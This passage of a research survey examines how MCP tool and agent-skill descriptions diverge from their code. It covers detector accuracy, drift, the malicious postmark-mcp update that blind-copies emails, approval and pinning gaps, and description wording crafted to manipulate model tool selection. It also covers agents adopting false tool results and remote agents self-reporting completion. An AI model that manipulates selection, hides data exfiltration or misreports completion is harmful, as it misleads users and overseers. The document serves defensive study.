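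In another case, a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (optical character recognition) has code that uploads the file to an outside company. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally, and label the case both overclaimed functionality and data leakage. But "local" could describe only the file. On that reading the description is true but omits the upload, which matters just as much to a user with a confidential contract.

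Only some of the texts about the tool disclose the upload. Glama's *convert_pdf_file*, a page in a public catalogue of tools, covers either the same tool or a close relative. The description given to the model doesn't mention an upload, though the code sends the file to a service called MinerU. The project's README, on PyPI's *MCP-PDF2MD* page, describes the tool as "powered by MinerU API" and instructs installers to register with MinerU for a key. The person who set up the server would therefore know that documents leave the computer, but a colleague who later uses it through a chat window might not, and neither would the model.

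In the last example, a tool's description offers "real-time local weather forecasts", but its code looks up exchange rates. This is most likely a copying mistake, and it may do less damage than the other two. The function is named `query_exchange_rates` and takes two currency codes, so if the server exposes those details to the model, the contradiction is visible before any call. A user who asks for the weather and gets an exchange rate will notice at once. The missing confirmation and the upload can go unnoticed because the user still gets the result they asked for.

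### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To test the detector on real tools, Shi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each tool's description matched its code, and a third settled disagreements. They found that eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. The study reports a precision of 96% (the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flags).

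The precision carries over to the full set of tools, but the recall does not. Half of the sample consists of passed tools, whereas in the full set the detector passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Each miss in the sample therefore stands for about 76 tools, and each false alarm for only about ten. The study doesn't adjust for this. Weighting each half by its real size gives the following estimate, which is a new calculation from the study's figures:

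| Detector's verdict | Tools | Inconsistent in hand check | Estimated inconsistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,831 |
| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 (13.0%) |

On this estimate, the detector found 1,831 of about 2,200 inconsistent tools, a recall of 83%. It missed about one in six, whereas the published figure implies a miss rate of one in forty.

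The estimate is rough because it rests on five misses in 200 tools. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 120 to 870 missed tools. The total would then be between about 1,950 and 2,700, or 11.5% to 16% of the tools checked, and the recall between 68% and 94%. Uncertainty about the false alarms changes the total by at most about 70. Checking another thousand passed tools by hand would narrow the range considerably.

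The same weighting shows how much the result depends on the wording of the prompts. On the 400 tools, the model caught only 47% of the inconsistent ones when given just the prompt to look for faithful descriptions. With just the prompt to look for unfaithful descriptions, it caught all of them but also flagged 53 tools whose descriptions matched their code. Scaled up to all 17,030 tools, the first prompt alone would flag between 5% and 9% of them and the second between 33% and 37%, even though the model and the seven subtypes are the same. Without the hand checks, there would be little reason to prefer any one of these rates to the others.

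Members of the research team did the hand checks using their own taxonomy, so the 13% includes vague descriptions and depends on what the team considered significant. It also excludes anything that can't be seen in the server's code, such as a fee charged by another system.

### MCPDiff and the other 13%

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), applied a detector called MCPDiff to 10,240 servers from three marketplaces and found substantial mismatches in 1,393 of them, or 13.6%. This is nearly the same number, but the two studies measured different things, so they don't confirm each other.

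MCPDiff works on whole servers. It parses the code, follows the chains of function calls, and has a language model summarize what each chain does. A language model also lists the features that the project's README and manifest files mention. The program then turns both lists into vectors, numerical representations of meaning, and calculates what share of the code's features has a counterpart in the documentation:

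| Level | Share of features that match | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | All | 5,303 (51.8%) |
| Mostly match | 80% to 100% | 3,544 (34.6%) |
| Partial match | 40% to 80% | 1,079 (10.5%) |
| Rare match | Under 40% | 314 (3.1%) |

The study's detector reads text written mainly for the people who install a server, even though the study's title refers to tool descriptions. The PDF converter could therefore do well in this study, because its README discloses the outside service, and badly in Shi and colleagues' study, because the text given to the model does not. A server could also have excellent tool descriptions and a README with little detail.

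MCPDiff also checks only for functions missing from the documentation, because Li and colleagues are looking for ones that an author may have concealed. They set aside cases where the documentation mentions a feature that the code lacks, which excludes overclaiming, the most common subtype in Shi and colleagues' data. Shi and colleagues built their own version of MCPDiff because no public code was available, and it caught 90 of their 197 confirmed inconsistent tools. This isn't quite a fair test, since MCPDiff was never meant to find many of them.

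The percentage of matching features is also a poor measure of risk. A server with 19 documented functions and one undocumented function that wipes a database would score 95% and count as "mostly match". MCPDiff starts from every function that no other function in the project calls, whether or not the server offers it to a model as a tool. One of the study's main examples is `killtree`, an undocumented function in a development framework that can terminate any process on the computer. This matters much more if an agent can call the function than if it's an internal utility.

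Such claims are hard to verify afterwards. For example, Li and colleagues report that the documentation of `longport-mcp`, a server for a stock trading service, omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. A copy of its README in Archestra's *LongPort MCP* catalogue entry lists trading among the features and includes a read-only setup. The developers may have added this after the study, or the detector may have counted functions as omitted unless they were individually named. Li and colleagues report no hand checks of MCPDiff's accuracy, so readers can't correct their 13.6% as they can Shi and colleagues' figure.

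The comparisons between groups of servers may be more useful than the total. The share of servers with partial or rare matches was 11% on one marketplace and 22% on another. Rare matches became less common as GitHub stars increased, but so did full matches, which fell from 53% of projects with fewer than ten stars to 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. Full matches probably fell because popular projects tend to be larger, and a README can't list every function of a large project.

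Studies of agent skills report even higher figures. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. Of the 633 skills Meng and colleagues studied, 319 were inconsistent, but 133 of the 633 came from Skill-Inject, a collection that contains skills with hidden harmful behavior. The other 500 were the most downloaded on a public marketplace, and at least 186 of them were inconsistent even if all 133 from Skill-Inject were.

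| Study | What it compares | What it mostly leaves out | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Description, name and schema with the tool's code | Effects outside the server's code | 11.2% of tools, 35% of servers |
| Li and colleagues | README and manifest with the server's code | Overclaims | 13.6% of servers |
| Fan and colleagues | A skill's documents, code and required environment | Undocumented extras | 67% of skills from GitHub |
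| Meng and colleagues | Declared with implemented behavior in a skill | Effects that stay inside the package | At least 37% of 500 popular skills |

### Which mismatches do damage

Fan and colleagues leave out undocumented extras because they regard them as typically benign. Li and colleagues do nearly the opposite and ignore overclaims. Fan and colleagues are concerned with overclaims, which make a task fail, and Li and colleagues with undocumented extras, which may do something the user never agreed to.

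To measure the first kind of harm, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks from real skills, each designed so that the most direct solution would run into one known inconsistency. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with a repaired one. Automatic checks scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Model | Original skill | Repaired skill | Runs where the model followed the fault into failure |
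|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% |

The models read the skill in 97% of runs, so they differed in what they did next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often worked around the fault, and repairing the skill helped it little. The kind of fault also mattered. Of the 97 runs in which a model followed a fault and failed, 41 involved an overclaim. When the documentation and the code contradicted each other outright, the models recovered in 13 of 18 runs.

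Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies in a skill is a poor guide to the risk of using it. Their evidence is good for task failure. However, the tasks forced the models to encounter the faults, so the percentages don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The repairs also usually changed the code to match the documentation, so part of the gain came from fixing the code.

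Their scores would not reflect the second kind of harm. The checks examine only the file that the agent produces, so a skill that produced a perfect file and also sent a copy to a stranger would get full marks. Better models may not help much either. A model can work around a missing feature because the call returns an error or the wrong output, but when the PDF converter uploads a contract and returns clean Markdown, nothing in the output shows the model that there is a problem.

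## How descriptions and behavior come apart over time

Suppose `renew_loan` charged no overdue fee when its developer described it, and the library introduced one in March. A survey in April would find an undisclosed fee, just as it would if the fee had been there from the start and the developer had left it out. A single snapshot of the description and code can't distinguish the two cases, so the estimate that about 13% of tools are inconsistent covers both. *From Docs to Descriptions*, which also surveyed servers at a single date, acknowledges that it can't capture descriptions that were accurate when written but became outdated after a code update.

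A marketplace that reviews each server only once, at publication, could catch a description that was wrong when written, but it would miss later changes, such as the fee introduced in March.

Drift is a mismatch that arises over time. The result of a member's renewal request depends on the description, the code, the environment the code runs in and the model that reads the description. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

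### The code changes under the same text

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared releases of real MCP servers between which the relevant tool definitions had not changed. The official Git server's 25 November 2025 release creates a file when called with a particular argument, but its 18 December release rejects the same call. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, a certain call changed the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects that call.

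Both changes were improvements, and DBHub's brought its code closer to what "read-only" suggests. But operators sometimes go back to an older release, or run old and new copies side by side during an update. When Kim and Kang sent calls written for the newer releases to the older ones, the Git server created the file in all three runs and DBHub changed the database in all five. A client that compared the definitions, or fetched them again, would have found no difference.

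### The postmark-mcp update

In the best-known case of a tool's code changing while its description stayed the same, the change was deliberate. `postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. In September 2025 the security company Koi discovered that the package had begun blind-copying an outsider on the emails it sent, starting with version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, also identifies that version as the first malicious one. Postmark told The Hacker News (2025) that it had nothing to do with the package and that someone had impersonated it.

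The tool's description did not change, as far as the published code shows. Koi reports that version 1.0.16 added only the blind copy. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and finds only two notable new lines, one for the blind copy and one that sets the reply address. Both lines are in the server's code, which a model does not receive.

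In the code that Snyk published, the `sendEmail` tool also had no description to change. The model gets the tool's name and short labels for its inputs, such as "Recipient email address", and these labels stayed true after the update. The server adds the blind copy after the call arrives, so it doesn't appear in the inputs. A user who checked every input before approving the call would have seen the right recipient, subject and text. The tool's reply repeats the recipient and subject, so the model had no sign of the copy afterwards either.

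Parts of the usual account are inaccurate or weakly supported. The package was legitimate for only about two days, since according to The Hacker News the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Koi nevertheless presents it as a tool that had earned its users' trust, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by starting from 1,500 downloads a week and guessing that a fifth of them were in active use. In the code for version 1.0.18, only `sendEmail` adds the blind copy, and a second tool that sends emails from templates does not, contrary to Koi's statement that the package copied every email.

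### The text changes after a user has approved it

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a third input, `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, point out that every old call still works, so the update is backward compatible by the usual software standard. However, a user might have approved the tool along with a rule about which commands it may run, and a rule that assumes one shell may fail once the agent can choose another.

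The new definition may describe the new tool perfectly well. The mismatch is between the tool and what the user agreed to.

Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public server packages and compared each release with the next. They found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these, every old call stayed valid, but at least 76 of the 580 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of these 76 came from two packages, so such changes may be rare outside a few servers.

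The researchers also checked whether eight clients and scanners ask for approval again when a tool's schema widens. Six do not. VS Code, for instance, identifies a tool by its name, so the user's approval carries over to the new version. The researchers couldn't determine the answer for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

### The surroundings change

A server can also fail or start behaving differently when nobody has edited its descriptions or its code. If `renew_loan` forwards requests to the library's main system, the fee introduced in March might exist only in that system.

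Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into a simpler version of this problem in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They wanted to test agents on old releases of real servers, but many no longer worked because web addresses were no longer active or other software they depended on had changed. They also checked remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to failed deployments as the servers evolved, so the decline reflects changes in the servers' code as well as in their surroundings.

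An AGENTS.md file can become outdated when the rest of the repository changes. The file in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs, lists `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The maintainers then edited the file twice without correcting the line. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used this line and two others to measure the effects of outdated instructions. The other two were a code location in a project called cog, which had remained uncorrected through 13 later edits to its file, and a procedure for adding a component in aghub, which had remained uncorrected through four.

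The researchers had two models fix bugs in 22 maintenance tasks and analyzed 732 runs. In each run, the line was left stale, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the file they had. But they tried the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs, and followed the stale procedure in about two thirds. They never used the stale location, because those tasks didn't require it.

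The stale test command could fail but appear to succeed. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests. The agents often passed its output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines, and the system then reported that the command had succeeded. In 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents recovered within a few steps, usually by searching the repository, but none repaired the file. A maintainer who looked only at the result would see a fixed bug and passing tests, and would have no reason to suspect that the next agent would run into the same missing folder.

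Correcting the line removed the wasted work. Deleting it helped less because some agents still guessed the old folder, and Sonnet took as many steps with no test command as with the stale one.

### A new model reads the same words differently

When a host switches to a new model, the description, the code and the surroundings can all stay the same. The description is as accurate as before, but the new model may act on it differently, so expectations people formed by watching the old model may be wrong. For example, one model might call `renew_loan` only when a member asks for a renewal, while its successor might renew all of the member's loans if the member mentions being away until June.

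The evidence for this kind of change is indirect, because these studies compare different models at one time rather than follow a product through an upgrade. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third, but the researchers detected no extra effort from the other model. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on the same altered tools. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost equal task-completion scores at the start, and each lost about a point on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.4's planning score fell from 5.71 to 3.87, while Sonnet's fell only from 6.76 to 6.17. A developer who had tested a server with one of these models could not have reliably predicted how the other would handle an update.

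### What MCP provides

MCP lets a server change its tools at any time. A server can declare that it supports list-change notifications, and the specification then recommends, but doesn't require, that it notify clients when its list of tools changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients have had to opt in to these notifications since the July 2026 release, by opening a subscription and naming the types they want. The notification contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The specification isn't explicit about whether a reworded description counts as a change to the list.

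The same release requires every tool list to include `ttlMs`, a hint about how long the client can treat the list as fresh. The Model Context Protocol's example value is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. During that time, a client that relies on its cached copy could show the model old text while the server runs new code. The delay may be much longer in practice. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* examined four hosts and found that they pick up new tool text at events such as a restart, a change to the configuration file or the user switching the server off and on.

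Even a prompt notification can arrive too late to affect a call the agent has already written. Kim and Kang built an artificial tool that sent to a safe recipient if the call didn't name one. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, wrote a call that relied on this default. While the call was waiting for permission, the server switched the default to a protected recipient and sent a list-change notification. Codex didn't change the call, and the new default took effect in all 12 such trials. GitHub's real server has changed a default in a similar way. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. If an agent read the newer description and left the setting out, but an older copy of the server handled the call, it would request a public repository.

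None of these features connects the text to the code. A tool definition has no field for a version number or a fingerprint of the program behind it. A server can report a version for itself, but its author chooses what to report. For example, the code that Snyk published for version 1.0.18 of `postmark-mcp` reports its version to clients as 1.0.0. A client therefore can't conclude from a tool's unchanged text that its code is also unchanged.

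### Pinning a definition by its hash

A client can at least make sure that the text doesn't change unnoticed. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. When the user approves a tool, the client stores the fingerprint of its definition. It then computes the fingerprint again each time it fetches the list:

```
at approval:      h  =  SHA-256(name, description, schema, annotations)
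at every fetch:   if SHA-256(current definition) ≠ h, block the tool and ask again
```

This is called pinning. It catches one of the four kinds of change:

| What changed | Example | Pinned definition |
|---|---|---|
| The code | `postmark-mcp` adds a blind copy | Misses it |
| The text | `execute_command` gains a `shell` input | Catches it |
| The surroundings | The library's main system introduces a fee | Misses it |
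| The model | A new model renews loans without being asked | Misses it |

Even the second row depends on what goes into the hash. The scanner mcp-scan used to pin tools by their descriptions alone. When Ameur and colleagues tested it on a tool whose schema had widened while its description stayed the same, mcp-scan gave no warning. Later versions dropped pinning.

Users who run a server on their own computer can instead pin the package to one version, so that new versions don't install automatically. Staying on version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would have avoided the blind copy. But a user who had pinned the November release of the Git server would have missed the December fix. Pinning also doesn't help with a remote server, because its operator can change the code without the user installing anything.

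Pinning the definition also interrupts users. Across the 604 releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, users would have been asked to approve existing tools again 2,004 times. Official servers would have averaged about one request for every three updates, and popular third-party servers more than eight per update. Users who face that many requests may well start approving them without reading them.

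Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that asks again only when the new schema might let the agent do something the old one didn't. It would have made 645 requests instead of 2,004, partly because it ignores edits to titles and descriptions, which accounted for 807 of the original requests. Ignoring them is reasonable if the aim is to limit what a call can contain, but the wording of a description also affects which calls the model makes. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, updates to tool descriptions were among the most harmful changes, lowering task scores by 0.81 points out of ten. In one case, a train ticket tool accepted either station names or station codes, and the edited description added that another tool could look up the codes. An agent that had searched all trains between two cities now looked up codes first and searched only two stations, and its score fell from perfect to 5.

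A user asked to approve that edit would probably have seen nothing wrong with it. Pinning can show that the text has changed, but the user still has to judge whether the change matters.

### How often does drift happen?

None of these studies measures the rate of drift, meaning how often a description that was faithful stops being so. Several come close:

| Study | What it examined | Result | Why it isn't a rate of drift |
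|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with several versions in the official MCP registry | 36.4% changed their registry description | Counts changed text, true or false |
| Liu and colleagues | 9,273 versions of 515 servers | 54.6% of the original tools had changed or gone by the latest version | Doesn't check descriptions against code |
| Ameur and colleagues | 604 releases of 39 packages | 1,197 changes to input schemas | Doesn't examine the code |
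| Kim and Kang | 32 releases of four servers | One change in behavior per server | Selected servers with known changes |
| Treude and Baltes | Context files in 356 repositories | 23.0% had potentially stale references | Gives a total at one date |

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest of these studies and covers every server in the official registry in August 2026. Just over half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or web addresses. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having drifted silently, but that category includes any server with a reworded description, even if the author only corrected a typo. About nine tenths of the servers in the category had a reworded description. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying because a user's requests would then go to the new host, although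 Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions. The descriptions Kraishan compared summarize whole servers, so the study can't show how often the text that models read has changed or whether it was still true.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked context files with a tool originally built to find outdated code references in README files. Mehtiyev and colleagues report that the tool found at least one potentially stale reference in 23.0% of the repositories. The percentage counts repositories rather than lines, so a repository is included even if a long file has only one outdated function name. The tool may also miss many outdated instructions, since a rule such as "Store all due dates in UTC" can go out of date without naming anything the tool could look up. None of the five studies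 covers A2A Agent Cards.

Measuring how often MCP tools and their descriptions stop matching looks feasible. Researchers could run a detector like DCIChecker on a server's past releases and count the tools that go from consistent to inconsistent. They would need to check those transitions by hand, because a detector that missed a mismatch in one release and caught it in the next would falsely report drift. This method would cover changes to the description and the code, but not changes in an outside service, which don't appear in a server's release history. Finding those would require running the tools repeatedly over months.

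## The incentive to overstate in tool descriptions and Agent Cards

Drift can make a description false without anyone meaning it to. But some authors also have a reason to make their software sound better than it is, because when a model picks one tool over another, the provider of that tool gets the call. The argument that providers will overstate goes like this:

1. When several tools could do a job, models choose between them by their text.
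2. Calls are worth something to the provider.
3. Hardly anybody checks whether the text is true.
4. So providers gain by writing whatever gets their tools selected.

A rough inequality shows what each claim contributes. Suppose an exaggeration brings a provider N extra calls, each worth v. Somebody finds it out with probability p, which costs the provider L. The exaggeration pays if

```
N × v  >  p × L
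```

The argument fails if exaggeration doesn't sway models (N is zero), if extra calls earn nothing (v is zero), or if customers and marketplaces catch and punish false claims often enough to make p × L large.

### How much the wording is worth

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited only the descriptions of tools. Some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as much. These edits combined several devices, such as an assertive tone, a claim about maintenance and an example of use. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, automated the process by repeatedly revising names and descriptions, and raised a tool's share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%.

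Edits like these mix empty persuasion with text that might help a model, such as an example. Wang (2026) separated the two in *Advertising to Agents*. Each trial gave a model one request and listings for two tools that could both handle it, and the model had to call one. Each pair of listings appeared in both orders. Some listings had added praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

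Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4 mini. In subject areas that Wang had held back for a final test, the gains were 35 and 31 points. Both models are small, and the results are provisional until independent raters confirm that none of the phrases makes a factual claim. Less controlled tests on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also suggested that praise raises a tool's share, with the weakest effect in Claude.

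Adding a checkable fact to a tool's description helped the tool no more than adding a superlative. With nano, "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" raised the tool's share by 28 points, and one superlative raised it by 31. With mini, each raised it by about 40 points. The models could not check the 9 km figure, so an invented one would presumably have worked as well.

Neither model ever picked a tool whose listing gave the wrong region or language for the request, however much praise the listing contained. But when a tool's stated limit was too small for the job, praise raised how often nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, nano had to choose between a tool with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit for a request involving a 300 MB file. It picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

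Users benefit when models act on stated restrictions, but this also increases the reward for leaving them out. A provider that says it covers only Europe will get no requests about Nairobi, though it may get half of them if it deletes that statement.

The description is also only part of what a model reads. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models sets of tools that differed in only one respect. Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. For example, when models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut its share of selections to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggests an ID number rather than an address. Tools were also chosen more often when their descriptions explained the parameters. Of 30 estimates of this effect, 21 were statistically significant,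 and all 21 were positive.

A listing's position can matter more than any wording. When Wang's two listings were identical, the first was picked about 72 percentage points more often than the second, though Claude favored the second in the exploratory tests. Authors usually can't control the order, so whoever runs the registry or the host may influence the choice as much as the author does.

### Competition also rewards clarity

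These results could somewhat reassure an honest provider, since several of the things that attract models are also useful. *From Docs to Descriptions* has the best evidence for this. Its researchers collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and had GPT-4o mini, a small model, compare descriptions with code and list the problems. They sorted these into 18 types under four dimensions of quality.

They then tested each dimension on ten kinds of server. For each server they generated several descriptions of the same code, some strong and some weak on one dimension, and had GPT-4o mini choose a server for each of 100 requests:

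| Dimension | What it requires | Most common defect (cases) | Selected when strong | Selected when weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | States what the tool does and when to use it | Repeated tool name (7,894) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | Agrees with the code | Wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | Covers inputs, return values and side effects | No description of return values (3,093) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
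| Conciseness | Leaves out clutter and jargon | Irrelevant details (2,904) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Functionality therefore accounted for 11.6 percentage points and accuracy for 8.8. Functionality mattered most for short requests such as "Read file", which give a model little other information. Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed.

The model tended to choose servers with accurate descriptions, but it didn't see their code, so it couldn't tell which descriptions matched it. It could detect some errors, such as a description that contradicts the schema, but otherwise it must have been responding to qualities that accurate descriptions tend to have, such as precise detail about parameters. The experiment didn't include descriptions that were precise, consistent and false, and there is no obvious reason a model would avoid them.

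The researchers also compared real servers. They formed ten groups of five servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars, and rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard. The server with the rewritten description received 72% of the selections on average, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Its share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. This is a large effect, but the baseline is chance rather than each server's share before the rewrite, and GPT-4o mini was again the only judge.

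The 72% is close to the 81% that *ToolTweak* reached through automated manipulation. The two tests used different tools and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a provider with a poor description could get most of the available gain by describing its tool properly. Exaggeration becomes more tempting once competitors also have good descriptions.

Models can also choose a tool because it is more capable. When an email had to be copied to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models in Li, Qiao and Gao's study chose that tool, even when it was listed second. A schema is somewhat harder to fake than praise, because a validator will check calls against it. But a developer could still add a `cc` field that the code ignores.

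### What a call is worth

Some operators earn money directly from calls by putting ads in the results. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 remote MCP servers that anyone can query and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Of 122,656 packages that run on the user's own computer, 52 served ads. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that cater to agents, but only ten servers referred to one in their tool descriptions or other metadata. The operators of about half of the 226 servers that returned ads during the test had inserted the ads themselves, mostly as unlabeled affiliate links that pay a commission on sales.

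These figures are a lower bound because they exclude servers behind a login, and they don't show how much anyone earned. Even so, advertising can't yet be giving many authors a reason to exaggerate.

Calls can bring in money in other ways. A shop's server may bring in orders, and a data company may charge for each query. But every extra call costs money for a hobbyist who publishes a free server and pays for the service behind it. The value of a call probably varies more between providers than anything else in the inequality.

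The incentive to overstate also requires competition. Someone who connects only one email server will use it however modestly its author describes it. Competition matters more when an agent searches a registry or a large collection of tools, because several providers may offer the same service. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, warn that if leading models share superficial preferences, they could distort entire tool marketplaces and put equally good competitors at a disadvantage.

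### Whether providers get caught

A provider whose tool disappoints might lose later calls, which could make exaggeration unprofitable. For that to happen, the agent has to notice the failure, record it and use the record the next time it chooses a tool.

Agents often don't notice when a tool returns false results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool, a code executor and a helper model, and corrupted what these returned. On average, the models adopted the false results more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68% of the time with web search. They often gave up correct answers they had produced without the tool. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer. The experiment didn't test overstated descriptions, but a tool with such a description may well return something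 plausible and wrong when an agent uses it for a task it can't do.

An MCP tool definition has no field for a tool's past performance, so keeping a record of it is up to the host. If the host doesn't, the model starts the next conversation with the same description and is just as likely to choose the same tool. Faghih and colleagues conclude that descriptions are an unreliable basis for choosing tools, since they are "decoupled" from what the tools do, and that models need a better one.

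People can catch some overstated descriptions. A company that pays for a translation service will notice if half the languages are missing, and it may cancel. The threat of losing customers therefore discourages overstatement most when the failure is visible and the same customer pays again. The threat is much weaker for a claim like the one in the trading tool's description, which mentioned a confirmation prompt that wasn't in the code. A user could rely on that claim for months and learn it was false only when an unwanted order went through.

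### Why one provider's praise leads to another's

Praise such as "world-class" is a special case, because nobody can prove it false, so p × L is close to zero. Wang uses a simple model from game theory to show what happens when two providers compete on these terms. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection, which Wang estimates at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini. With κ = 23, a provider's share of the calls depends on both listings:

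| | Rival's listing is plain | Rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Own listing is plain | 50% | 4% |
| Own listing has praise | 96% | 50% |

Adding praise gives the provider a larger share whatever the rival does. The gain is also the same in both columns:

```
κ/(κ+1) − 1/2   =   1/2 − 1/(κ+1)   =   (κ−1) / (2(κ+1))
```

The gain from adding praise is 46 percentage points for nano, or 92% of the provider's fair share of 50%. For mini it is 82% of the fair share. Adding praise is worthwhile unless the effort outweighs this gain, and a few adjectives take almost no effort. But when both providers add praise, each is back at 50%, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and neither gains.

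The exact figures deserve little weight. For nano, κ was about 5 when the praised tool came first in the list and 130 when it came second, and applying the model to larger registries requires further assumptions. The argument requires only that praise helps a tool and is easy to add.

The competition in *From Docs to Descriptions* has the same structure, because if all five providers improved their descriptions, they would share the calls as before. But users would then have five clear descriptions. When providers compete by praising their tools, users get longer listings that are no more informative, and models are more likely to pick a tool whose limit is too low.

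A registry could remove the incentive to praise a tool by hiding sales text from the model and listing capabilities in structured fields. In Wang's tests with numeric limits, this raised the rate at which nano picked the capable tool from 49% to 88%. Warning the models that some tools were commercial partners was less reliable and changed the choices of only one in five models. Providers could still gain by entering false numbers in the structured fields, and Wang notes that a registry would also need to verify them.

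### Have authors responded?

In theory, providers gain by overstating what their tools and agents can do, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that overclaiming was the most common mismatch between tool descriptions and code. That fits the incentive to overstate, but it also fits their suggestion that developers describe features they intend to build.

*From Docs to Descriptions* found more omission than overstatement. It counted 572 cases in which a description included behavior that the code lacked, but 931 of undeclared behavior and 773 of missing side effects. An omission can also be self-serving, as when a description leaves out a fee. But 2,972 cases lacked guidance on when to use the tool, which authors trying to get their tools selected would be unlikely to leave out, because it helps a tool get selected. The researchers describe the usual pattern as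 "Code-First, Description-Last", and in March 2025 carelessness probably explained more of the faults than the desire to be selected did.

That was only a few months after MCP's release, when most authors had little reason to think about whether a model would pick their tool over another. No study compares the descriptions of commercial and hobby servers or tracks them as competition grows, so nobody knows how much the incentive has changed descriptions since then.

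### How an orchestrator chooses an agent

With A2A, the text has even more influence. A typical delegation goes like this:

1. The orchestrator gets the address of a possible agent. A2A has no search service of its own, so the address may come from the user, a registry or a developer's configuration.
2. It fetches the Agent Card, usually from the fixed address on the provider's website.
3. It puts the card's prose (the name, description and skills) into its model's context.
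4. The model decides from this text whether the agent suits the task.
5. As Ghumare explains, the orchestrator goes down the card's list of connection methods and takes the first one that it supports. It then sends the task.
6. The remote agent reports states such as "working" and "completed", and returns any results.

The remote agent itself reports the task as "completed" in step 6, so the same party makes the promise and reports that it has kept it. If the invented Library Desk agent reported a task as completed without sorting out the fine, the orchestrator would have to check another source, such as the member's account, to find out.

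A2A does not require agents to reveal their internal workings, which also rules out the kind of check that Shi and colleagues ran on MCP servers, whose code was public. An outsider can test a claimed skill only by giving the agent work and examining the result.

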